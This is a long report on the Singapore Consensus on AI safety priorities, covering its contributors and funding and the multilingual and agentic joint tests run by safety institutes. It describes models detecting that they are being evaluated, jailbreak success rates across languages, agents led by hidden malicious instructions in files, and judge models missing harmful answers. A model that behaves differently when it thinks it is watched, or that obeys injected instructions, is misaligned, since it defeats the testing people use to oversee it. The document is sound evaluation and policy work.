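The largest increase they cite is in realistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse. According to estimates in the 2026 edition, these rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. A percentage that large usually means that the starting number was very small, so it is a better guide to the speed of the change than to its scale. For scale, the same passage reports that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

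Open-weight models went from a passage on tampering in the 2025 edition to their own section in 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 edition puts them 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. Even 12 months leaves little time. Suppose a company finds that its new closed model could seriously help criminals, and adds filters and watches for suspicious users. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears within a year, anyone can download it and switch the filters off. The company's safeguards would have been useful mainly because they gave everyone else a few months to prepare.

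The best available protection seems to be keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later training in that subject as methods applied after the main training did. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, has also improved somewhat. In 2025 the Singapore Consensus reported that attackers could often undo safeguards with dozens of steps of further training. By 2026 the best methods could withstand several hundred steps, which is still not many for a determined attacker. The Singapore Consensus describes benefits of open-weight models as well as dangers, since they spread power more widely and let independent researchers study them.

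The third major change concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. This can make a test useless, because the model may behave differently in ordinary use. The 2025 edition mentions in passing that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it concludes it is in a simulation. By 2026 this had become a practical problem for testers. When the research organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment with its developer's intentions.

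The writers suggest removing clues that a model could use to tell it is being tested, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during tests. Nobody knows how well this will work. More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but models are getting better at recognising tests, and it is unclear how reliably future models could spot a well-designed one. Until researchers know more, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

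Two topics that had their own sections in the 2025 edition lost them in 2026. One was metrology, the science of measurement. The other was small AI models that researchers deliberately build with a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to see whether safety methods can detect it. The 2025 edition said that too few people were working on such models. The 2026 summary of key updates does not mention the change. A companion report on managing the risks of AI agents takes up part of the space instead.

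### From a policy area to a research task

The 2026 edition begins with a short note that sorts the research priorities by policy area and gives the section of the report where each one appears, because policymakers such as health ministers are unlikely to look under technical terms like "tamper-resistant unlearning". The seven areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For each area, the note explains what is at stake and lists the research that the contributors consider most urgent.

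The concern in biological security is that a model could help someone develop a weapon, possibly one capable of causing a pandemic. The writers report that frontier models have outperformed experts with doctorates at helping with laboratory protocols in virology. Several developers have said that they can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. Neither finding shows that an untrained person could make a weapon. Answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, and developers might be unable to rule out the risk because their tests are too weak to settle the matter.

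The note therefore first recommends better measurement. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model, and the difference is the model's contribution. If people with the model do no better, it has added little in that setting, however good its answers look. The note also recommends practical thresholds, so that a developer or a government knows which result would make the risk unacceptable. Without a threshold agreed beforehand, a developer could decide that a worrying result is acceptable.

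The other requests are about reducing the risk. The note asks for shared filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data. Sharing them should be fairly easy because, as the note points out, no developer benefits from having such text in its data. The note also asks for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and for tests of whether someone could easily train it back in. Finally, it asks for screening further up the supply chain, for example of orders placed with companies that make DNA. Such screening does not depend on the model, so it could still help if every other safeguard failed.

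This is a sensible set of projects, and a research agency could use it to write a call for proposals. A research agenda has limits, however. Scientists can design a method for screening DNA orders, but they cannot make suppliers in every country use it. The limit is even greater for child safety, where, according to the note, the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that people can easily remove.

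### Objections and replies

The report binds no one, which is an obvious criticism of it. A company's researchers can agree in Singapore that open-weight models need better safeguards, and the company can still release one without them the next month. The contributors would answer that they never meant the report to be binding. The 2026 edition describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and its contributors hope to influence what funders support and what information competitors share. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials defend the 2025 edition as "not merely a list of ideas" but a shared research roadmap and a common vocabulary for countries that want to cooperate.

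This is a fair answer for problems that nobody knows how to solve. But according to the 2026 report, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and market incentives were not enough to get companies to use them. It adds that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. If so, a better research agenda would have done little to prevent those incidents, because companies lacked sufficient reason to act on what they already knew. The report acknowledges this and calls for stronger incentives and accountability, but it is voluntary and cannot supply them.

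Another objection is that the report is too broad to rank anything. Each edition covers more than twenty topics, from the honesty of chatbots to the design of institutions for AI agents, and almost any safety researcher's work seems to fit somewhere. The drafting process probably encourages this breadth, because when a hundred specialists comment on a draft, each can see what is missing from their own field, and adding a paragraph offends fewer people than deleting one.

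The 2026 edition does more to rank priorities than the first. Its summary singles out three groups as critical: preventing and coping with misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling models that undermine human oversight. It also gives some rough deadlines. For example, it says that improving tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. Readers can still summarise the priorities differently. GovInsider, for instance, described it as focusing on societal resilience, autonomous agents and open-weight models, which is also defensible because the report gives both resilience and agents a prominent place.

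The report helps a funder reject projects outside its list more than it helps her choose between projects on it. It describes both uplift studies and DNA screening as urgent, for example, but doesn't say which would prevent more harm for the same money. To compare them, the contributors would have to estimate how likely different disasters are, which is the question they disagree on most.

The last objection is that the report leaves out policy, which may decide whether anyone uses the research. Both editions exclude research on AI policy from their scope, although the 2025 edition says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient, and the 2026 edition calls them "far from sufficient" on their own.

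Participants probably had to leave policy out to reach agreement. Rivals may benefit from sharing some safety research, but a recommendation to license frontier models, for example, would have split the group and put the officials in it in a difficult position. Still, the 2026 document takes some mild policy positions. It calls on policymakers to establish more transparency and reporting by frontier developers, and it argues that treating AI as a race between global powers serves no country's population. This suggests that such a group can agree on somewhat more than its official scope allows, at least when the wording is general.

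### The offers of funding

In her speech on 18 May 2026, Teo said the organisers were "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research projects the Consensus prioritises. She hoped these projects would be "a tangible way to move us from dialogue to action". She did not say who made the offers, how much they were worth or which projects they would fund.

The July report adds little. Its writers hope it "can inform research funding", but the main text does not announce a fund or invite applications. At the ministers' meeting in May 2025, participants wanted governments to help pay for joint research by industry and academia. Teo's remark a year later might refer to money from governments, companies or charities.

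An offer in a minister's speech is weak evidence that research will follow, because donors often attach conditions or change their minds. Stronger evidence would be a funder naming a grant, its size and the part of the Consensus it supports. Even then, the funder might have paid for the same work without the report, since uplift studies and safeguards for open-weight models were already active fields before the scientists met in Singapore in 2026.

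## Who organises and attends, and who is missing?

Singapore's government organises the exchanges, and two private organisations, one American and one Chinese, help run them. Each edition of the Singapore Consensus lists well over 100 people, about seven in ten of whom work for American, Singaporean or Chinese organisations. Staff of the leading American AI developers took part in both editions, and staff of several large Chinese technology companies joined in 2026. The most obvious gap is the US federal government, which has nobody on either list as far as the affiliations show. Australia had one contributor in 2025 and apparently none in 2026.

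### Organisers and committees

IMDA organised the first exchange with support from Teo's ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. The press gave Max Tegmark more of the credit. *Researchers reboot push for AI safety after Paris summit bust* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Star, describes him as a conference organiser and as president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. FLI is best known for an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The 2025 edition of the Consensus lists Tegmark under his university, MIT, so a reader could easily miss FLI's part in the meeting, although three other contributors gave FLI as an employer.

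The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is clearer about who did the work. It lists a seven-person secretariat, with four members from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from FLI. The same three organisations supplied five of the seven writing coordinators. The other two, Casper and Mindermann, work at universities.

Concordia's role grew the most. In 2025 two of its staff were ordinary contributors. A year later its founder, Brian Tse, sat on the steering committee, one employee was a lead writer, and two others helped run the secretariat. Chinese participants therefore had people on the organising team who knew their institutions and could hear objections before the meeting. The same arrangement may have made American officials more careful about taking part, though there is no direct evidence of this.

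The committee changed in a similar way. In 2025, three of its eight members worked for American organisations, two for Chinese ones and the rest for Canadian or Singaporean ones. In 2026, five of its 14 members worked for Chinese organisations, four for American, three for Singaporean and two for Canadian ones. Nobody on either committee worked for a company that builds frontier models. The closest was Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Although Britain has the oldest safety institute, it had no seat in either year.

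### Who pays

The organisers' public accounts of the exchanges give no budget and name no sponsors. IMDA's role as organiser suggests that Singaporean taxpayers covered much of the cost, including the hotel on the resort island of Sentosa that hosted the second exchange. It is unclear whether participants paid for their own flights.

The money for the Singapore AI Safety Institute is easier to trace. The institute says the S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre comes from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding agency. That grant is not a budget for the exchanges.

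Some participants fund AI safety research. Michael Belinsky of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, took part in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of FLI, took part in 2026. Digital Watch also describes him as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, both of which had staff on the 2026 contributor list. Teo mentioned offers of funding in her 2026 speech but gave no names, so it is unclear whether they came from people like these.

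### Smaller groups around the exchanges

Several organisations hold events in Singapore that bring together some of the same people. The most active local one is the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), which supports AI safety researchers. Four of the 2026 contributors were connected with it, though none was on the secretariat. The hub arranged a workshop on the first edition of the Consensus with Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS dialogues. The invitation, Concordia AI's *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, asks for "diverse voices" to discuss what works and what is missing. Thirty-eight people had signed up, and IMDA supported the event.

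The hub is also trying to keep researchers in the city for longer than a weekend. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* runs from 21 September to 4 December 2026 and provides a stipend of S$5,000 a month, housing, travel and up to US$30,000 of computing power per project. The mentors include researchers from Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan. Eleven weeks of joint work on one problem could do more for cooperation than a day of commenting on a draft, because the fellows have to agree on methods and results. Presumably only a small number of people will take part.

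In April 2025, the month of the first exchange, the American non-profit FAR.AI held a workshop in Singapore on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It later opened an office there. Its head, Adam Gleave, contributed to both editions of the Consensus.

AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings alongside larger events, focuses more on companies. It held a closed-door workshop in Singapore on safety protocols, evaluation and crisis response. IMDA co-hosted it, and the partners included a French safety centre and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*. Two people from AI Safety Connect contributed to the 2026 Consensus, as did Supheakmungkol Sarin of AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works with policymakers in the region.

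These groups give the exchange some continuity, and IMDA is involved in much of their work. They also make the field look larger than it is, because the same few dozen people attend many of the events.

### Who the contributors are

The 2025 edition of the Consensus names 113 people and the 2026 edition names 115, counting each committee member, writer and contributor once. The 2026 count excludes five people who appear only in the secretariat list, because the 2025 edition has no such list.

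The table counts each person under the first employer given, and each employer under the country where it or its parent company has its head office. Google DeepMind therefore counts as American, and people's nationalities are not considered. Singapore's website seems to follow a similar rule, since Singapore Conference on AI's *Kwan Yee NG* (2025) places a Concordia employee under China. Safety institutes and intergovernmental bodies count as government, while public research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab count with universities. "Civil society" covers non-profits, think tanks and social enterprises. In each cell, the first number is for 2025 and the second for 2026.

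| Country of employer | Companies | Government bodies | Universities and public research | Civil society | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 / 9 | 1 / 0 | 11 / 4 | 19 / 18 | 44 / 31 |
| Singapore | 3 / 3 | 9 / 8 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 4 | 21 / 28 |
| China | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 13 | 2 / 3 | 15 / 21 |
| United Kingdom | 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 5 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 12 / 6 |
| Canada | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 3 |
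| Japan and South Korea | 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 3 |
| Australia | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Elsewhere, international or country unclear | 2 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 8 / 16 |
| Not classified | – | – | – | – | 0 / 7 |
| Total | 19 / 20 | 22 / 15 | 46 / 36 | 26 / 37 | 113 / 115 |

The figures are approximate. Seven of the 2026 contributors do not fit clearly into one row and column by affiliation, and a stricter or looser sorting rule would move a few others. The official web page for the first exchange, Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025), has 111 entries, while the report lists 113 names.

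The biggest change among companies is the addition of Chinese ones. None was on the 2025 list, but in 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group and RealAI, a smaller AI security company, each had one contributor. This matters because companies have to build the safeguards that university researchers recommend. DeepSeek, whose open-weight models helped make safeguards an urgent subject, is on neither list.

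The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had 11 contributors between them in 2025 but only six at the second meeting in 2026, when xAI had none. None of those six people had contributed in 2025. About 35 people appear on both years' lists of contributors, most of them from the committee, the organisers, universities and non-profits. Most of the companies have kept coming, but the exchange has not yet built up a group of company researchers who know each other from earlier meetings.

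The number of contributors from American universities fell from 11 to four, and the number from MIT fell from six in 2025 to none, probably because the second exchange had no conference like ICLR to draw doctoral students and young researchers from. Tsinghua's numbers also fell, from eight to three. More contributors from non-profits offset much of the decline, possibly because attending such meetings is part of their staff's job.

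### What a name on the list commits anyone to

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) states that contributors speak for themselves. This applies to officials as well as company staff. Kat Lyness of the UK's AI Security Institute contributed in 2026, but this did not mean that the British government had adopted the report or promised to fund any of the research.

Listed affiliations can be misleading. Dan Hendrycks appears under xAI in 2025 and under the Center for AI Safety in 2026. He had been advising xAI while running the Center, so someone who read only the 2025 list might think xAI had sent a full-time employee.

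Tegmark summarised the first exchange by telling AFP that "the Americans and the Chinese agree" about the work that needs doing. This is fair if he meant the scientists in the room, but it would be wrong to apply it to the two governments, neither of which had an identifiable national official among the contributors.

A participant's name is still informative, because employers usually know when their staff fly abroad for a conference on company or government business, and they could have refused. An employee who has argued over a draft for two days can also explain it to colleagues afterwards. For a government, that may be more useful than a signature, if the employee works somewhere with influence over policy. Whether participants work in such places varies a good deal between the United States, China, the UK and Australia.

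### The four governments

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Singapore's main AI agreements with the United States predate the renaming. In October 2023 the two governments announced an AI Governance Group, and in June 2024 they published shared principles on AI and said they would exchange more information on safety. These are statements of intent, which a new administration can let lapse without formally cancelling them.

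Nobody from the centre seems to have contributed to either edition. The only American official on the 2025 list worked for New York City's technology office. In 2026 the nearest equivalent was Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who led NIST's work on AI risk before leaving government. She could explain NIST's thinking but could not speak for the agency or take decisions back to it.

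The reason for the centre's absence is not public. The organisers may not have invited it, it may have declined, or someone from the centre may have attended without contributing. The absence limits what the exchange can do. Since the executive order of June 2026, the US government can get access to some frontier models before release, so its testers may learn about problems that the scientists in Singapore cannot yet study.

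Instead of a single government institute like Britain's, China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of research institutions that appeared in public in February 2025. Three of its members, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, supplied ten of the 21 Chinese contributors in 2026. The academy works under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its two contributors probably have the closest ties to the Chinese government of anyone on either list. The Chinese state was therefore less distant from the exchange than the zeros in the table suggest.

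Singapore's official channel with Beijing is the digital policy dialogue, which first met in June 2024 and covers data as well as AI. It gives officials a regular occasion to compare policies, but it doesn't commit their institutions to test models together.

Of the four, the UK has the most specific agreement with Singapore, the November 2024 memorandum of cooperation between their safety institutes. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name three months later, when ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security. It still takes part in the wider discussion, and its director, Adam Beaumont, sat on a panel with Teo in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). But the institute went from three contributors to one at the exchanges.

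British and Singaporean universities also work together without needing a government agreement. *Advancing Responsible AI Through UK–Singapore Research Collaboration* (2026), from the National University of Singapore's FinTech Lab, describes an intensive workshop where 18 researchers from the two countries developed projects on how to check AI systems across different cultures and legal systems.

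Australia signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but its government announced an AI safety institute only in November 2025, with a planned start in early 2026. Its representation before that was thin. In July 2025, a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report*, listed the members of the report's advisory panel, to which 30 countries could each nominate someone, and Australia's entry read "Awaiting nomination".

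Australia's agreement with Singapore is the oldest of the four. It is a memorandum on AI that accompanied the digital economy agreement that took effect in December 2020. The memorandum provides for sharing good practice and cooperating on ethical governance, and it predates the tools and worries that led to the exchanges. Australia's one contributor, Jiajun Liu, was from the national science agency, CSIRO, and took part in 2025. Nobody from the new institute seems to have contributed in 2026, although it was due to be open by then. The institute may have had more urgent work in its first months, and could easily contribute to a third exchange.

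Singapore's institute singles out Japan, Canada and South Korea as partners for bilateral technical work. It works with Japan on translating safety tests, with Canada on checking how consistently AI models grade answers in different languages, and with South Korea on studying data leaks by AI agents. It meets the American, British and Australian bodies mainly through the network of institutes and its joint tests, and China is not in that network. Its closest working partners are therefore institutes in middle-sized countries with similar problems, including languages that American developers test less thoroughly than English.

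### Complaints about who is in the room

The lists partly support the complaint that a few powerful countries dominate. The United States, China and Singapore together account for 80 people in each edition. Singapore's share is large because it is the host, and the other two build most frontier models, so an exchange without them would have little point. The absence of neighbours whose needs Singapore says it wants research to reflect is harder to justify. No organisation from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam clearly appears on either list.

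The organisers know about this problem. In her 2026 speech, Teo asked the AI community to broaden participation, because frontier AI affects many societies but few countries shape it. She said that IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub were working with the United Nations Development Programme to connect the exchange with the UN's Global Dialogue, and one of the programme's officials contributed to the report. IMDA officials also point to a red-teaming challenge that Singapore organised to test advanced models in the region's languages and against its values. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the challenge included experts from all four of those countries and from China, India, Japan and South Korea.

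The challenge addresses the complaint about testing well, because a Thai or Vietnamese speaker can find failures that a test in English would miss, and developers can then fix them. But it only partly addresses the choice of research priorities. Experts from the region helped find faults in models that others had built, while a different group decided in Singapore which problems the world's researchers should work on next.

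The Consensus is also written in English, which favours people who can argue quickly over wording in that language. Translating a draft for written comments would help somewhat, but people would still have to discuss it in one room. At the New Delhi panel, the moderator reminded Teo of Bengio's point that evaluations need adapting to different cultures and norms. The process for deciding which evaluations to develop arguably needs adapting too.

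Another complaint is that one school of thought about safety has too much influence. Many of the civil society contributors come from organisations concerned mainly with extreme risks, such as FLI, the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research and ControlAI. FLI also has a place in the secretariat, and it had six people on the 2026 list, as many as the five American developers combined. Organisations that mainly study discrimination, surveillance or working conditions are much rarer. A different set of guests might have spent less time on loss of control and more on such problems as AI systems that wrongly refuse people welfare payments.

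The result does have some balance, however. Humane Intelligence, which involves the public in testing AI systems, had a contributor both times, and Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, joined in 2026. The report discusses harms to children and to people with mental health problems at length, and few would dismiss these as remote. Song and colleagues say they tried to include terms and topics suggested by academia, industry and civil society. This can fill gaps that participants notice, but it does not help with topics whose specialists were not invited.

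The proposed remedy is to keep revising the Consensus, and IMDA officials invite comments from governments, companies and civil society. The second edition had somewhat broader participation. India went from no contributors to two, and several Geneva-based organisations joined. Most of the newcomers from outside the big countries came from non-profits, which can widen the range of views but have no models to test and lack government-scale research budgets.

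## What have the joint tests led from Singapore found?

The joint tests found that AI models' safeguards are usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and that AI agents often mishandle private information even when nobody is trying to trick them. They also found that a model used to grade other models can miss half of the harmful answers. The institutes ran the tests mainly to improve their methods. They tested models that are now old or they did not name, so the results are little help in deciding whether today's frontier models are safe.

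### The network and its exercises

Most of the tests come from the international network of AI safety institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China is not a member. In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). The American and British institutes had also dropped the word "safety" from their names earlier that year. The network's new name fits the joint work fairly well, because most of it is about how to measure what models do.

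The network has published reports on three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, and its report names only them, so it is unclear what the other members contributed. The pilot included results for Swahili and Yoruba, but no African institution had a documented role in analysing them.

The second exercise tested models in ten languages. The network presented a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in Paris on 11–12 February 2025. The third exercise was about AI agents, and its results came out in July 2025 to accompany a network meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

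The United States took part in the first two exercises but not the third. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise when they wrote in November 2026, so the network's newest joint results were by then more than a year old. Meanwhile, Singapore has worked with South Korea on a separate test of whether agents leak data.

| | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 (fraud and leaks) | Singapore–Korea test, June 2026 |
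|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | Nine | Nine | Two |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two, unnamed | Three, unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Material | 699 prompts in the full set | 156 tasks per language | 12 scenarios, each run 10 times per model by each institute |
| Graders | Humans and one model | Humans and two models | One model, with human review |
| Result | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable on average | 46% and 23% of tasks passed on average | 15% to 58% of runs fully correct and fully safe |

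The percentages in the last row measure different things, and they do not show that models became less safe between 2025 and 2026.

### The same questions in ten languages

Developers train and test their models mostly in English, so safeguards in other languages may have gaps that nobody has looked for. MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* gives this as the reason for the language exercise, which Singapore led with Japan and the UK. Australia took part before it had its own safety institute. Its government borrowed experts from the national science agency, a university and three smaller organisations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

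Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Gemma 2 from Google. Gemma 2 came out in June 2024 and the first open-weight version of Mistral Large a month later, so both were at most about eight months old during the exercise. By late 2026 they were roughly two years old, and developers had released much stronger models.

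The test prompts came from existing collections. The full set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its instructions. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some were harmless questions, included to see whether the models were too cautious. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, mostly using machine translation corrected by native speakers. They did not use the full set in every language. For example, the Canadian institute tested 148 prompts in Cantonese and 248 in Farsi.

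Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models. A third model then judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators answered the same two questions, and their answers took precedence when they disagreed with the third model.

When people judged the responses, every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result for both models. Jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language, and intellectual property was the strongest in most. English did worse than other languages on privacy, where its acceptability rate was up to 14% below the best language's. A model's responses are therefore usually, but not always, most acceptable in English.

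Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. In French, the average was within about 1% of the English one, but the two models resisted one type of jailbreak over 90% of the time and another only 20% of the time. When attacks in Korean and English were compared, 127 worked in only one language, 98 of them in Korean and 29 in English.

Many answers were acceptable only because the model had failed to understand the question. Some Telugu replies mixed several scripts or discussed an unrelated film star. The annotator marked many of these as harmless, which was correct under the rules, but a later model with better Telugu could give competent help with a crime in some of the same cases. A good safety score in a language the model speaks badly is therefore partly due to its inability to give useful answers.

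### How translation and scoring change a result

In one test, a user asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. In English, one of the models sensibly advised avoiding the neighbour and telling the authorities. In Farsi, it gave much the same advice but also suggested talking to the neighbour directly, which could get someone hurt. The human annotator accepted the English answer and rejected the Farsi one. The judge model accepted both, so a tester who relied on it would have found no difference between the two languages in this case.

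The Japanese institute's figures, which come from a larger number of prompts, show how much this can matter. Jailbreak attempts against one of the models succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% of the time in Japanese. For the other model, the rate rose from 23% to 33%. Testing only in English would have made the two models look about equally resistant, even though attacks in Japanese succeeded nearly twice as often against the first model as against the second.

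The institute also compared human and automatic scores for 400 Japanese answers to the separate set of prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property. For the first model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable answers. The judge caught only 41 of them, so it would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%. For the second model, the annotators found 30 unacceptable answers and the judge found 11. The judge correctly identified the worse model and never rejected an answer that a human had accepted. It could be useful for a first pass, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it to decide whether a model was safe enough.

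The true gap could be larger. The Japanese annotators could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, which may have drawn them towards the judge's view. The Japanese team recommended hiding this information in future, and in the next exercise the organisers kept the judges' verdicts separate from the annotation sheets.

Among the ten languages, disagreement between the judge and the annotators was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin Chinese at 10.6%. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, because the judge tended to treat the warning as sufficient. In one French test, a model included a secret password in its refusal to reveal it, and the judge marked the secret as safe.

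Human scores have problems too. Most languages had very few annotators. The Korean institute had four, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. But Vij and colleagues report that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote, rather than in how strictly annotators scored it.

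Translation errors can also change what a prompt tests. In one case, the English original asked for help to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word for copying, so a model that helped with the Malay request was not necessarily less safe. Legal differences cause similar problems. One prompt treated copying a poem by T.S. Eliot as a copyright violation, but the Canadian annotator pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

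Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This would make the tests more realistic but harder to compare. If the Malay and English prompts contain different names, laws and crimes, a difference in the scores could come from the prompts as well as the model. The institutes will probably need both literal translations, to compare languages, and local prompts, to find the problems that people in each country face.

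### Asking people in the region to find the faults

Red-teaming challenges are one way to get local prompts, because participants write their own instead of translating someone else's. IMDA and Humane Intelligence held the first Singapore challenge, which focused on the Asia-Pacific, in November and December 2024, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. People took part in person and online.

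*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, presents the challenge as a method that other countries could easily copy. It also reports that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks and could help small companies that cannot afford such testing themselves. The data may prove more useful than any count of successful attacks, because a benchmark built from the participants' best examples lets testers put the same questions to every new model. Participants are trying to cause failures, so their success rate depends on their skill and persistence and does not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

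Singapore's institute has since published the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*, which covers a further challenge. Repeating the challenge is worthwhile because developers can fix reported faults and new models may have different ones.

### Agents are harder to test than chatbots

The third exercise looked at what agents do, because an agent can send money or publish a password, while a chatbot only produces text. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

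To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes wrote or adapted 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. They gave the agents simulated tools, such as email and file search, so the agents could not cause real damage. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent was supposed to refuse. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or website containing a hidden malicious instruction, which it was supposed to ignore. The rest were ordinary tasks with an easily missed risk. For example, an agent might have to post several tweets from a file, and if one contained a password, it was supposed to leave that tweet out or ask the user about it.

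The better of the two models, a large closed one, passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language. The other, a smaller open-weight model, passed 14% to 35%. Overall, pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages, but only because of the first model. Seah and colleagues think the results may mean that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots, but they warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks.

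These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because a task also counted as failed if the agent refused a harmless request or could not operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, sometimes because the simulated tools did not work like the real ones. An incompetent agent could therefore get the same score as a malicious one, whereas in the language exercise incompetence made some models look safer. For this reason, the institutes recommend scoring ability separately from safety and reporting results for each type of task.

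Grading was also harder than before. The two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one task, the judges treated a user's request for an agent to transfer money from stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge wrote that the agent had started the task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

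Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. In the English tests this happened at least twice with the first model and five times with the second. One agent created a false identity as requested and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. This is hard to interpret, because the agent may have broken the rule only because it thought nothing was real, in which case the test overstated the danger. The usual worry is the reverse, that models behave more safely when they recognise a test and so appear less dangerous than they are.

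The cybersecurity part had the narrower purpose of finding out how much a test's set-up affects its result. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 competition-style hacking exercises, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. They then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's general instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of its tools. The choice of benchmark mattered most, since both models did far worse on the 40 professional-level exercises than on the other 79.

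The testers also checked whether the agents had failed because of the limit on how much text they could use. On the harder exercises, one model used its whole allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts. Doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate, so the model had apparently been stuck rather than short of text. Without this check, a developer might blame a poor result on the limit.

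On the easier benchmark, each model solved about half of the 79 exercises in some of its ten attempts but failed them in others (39 exercises for one model and 45 for the other). A single attempt at each would have given a rather arbitrary picture of which exercises the models could solve. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five would probably have been enough. The tests of fraud and leaks used only one run for each model and language, so small differences between languages may well be chance, since a difference of 2% is only about three of the 156 tasks.

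### Data leaks in ordinary office work

During the third exercise, testers noticed that agents had trouble with sensitive data even when a task was harmless. To study this more closely, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes designed 12 scenarios, six each, in which an agent did routine work such as handling a refund, booking a flight or preparing material for new employees. Nobody attacked the agent or asked it for anything improper. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

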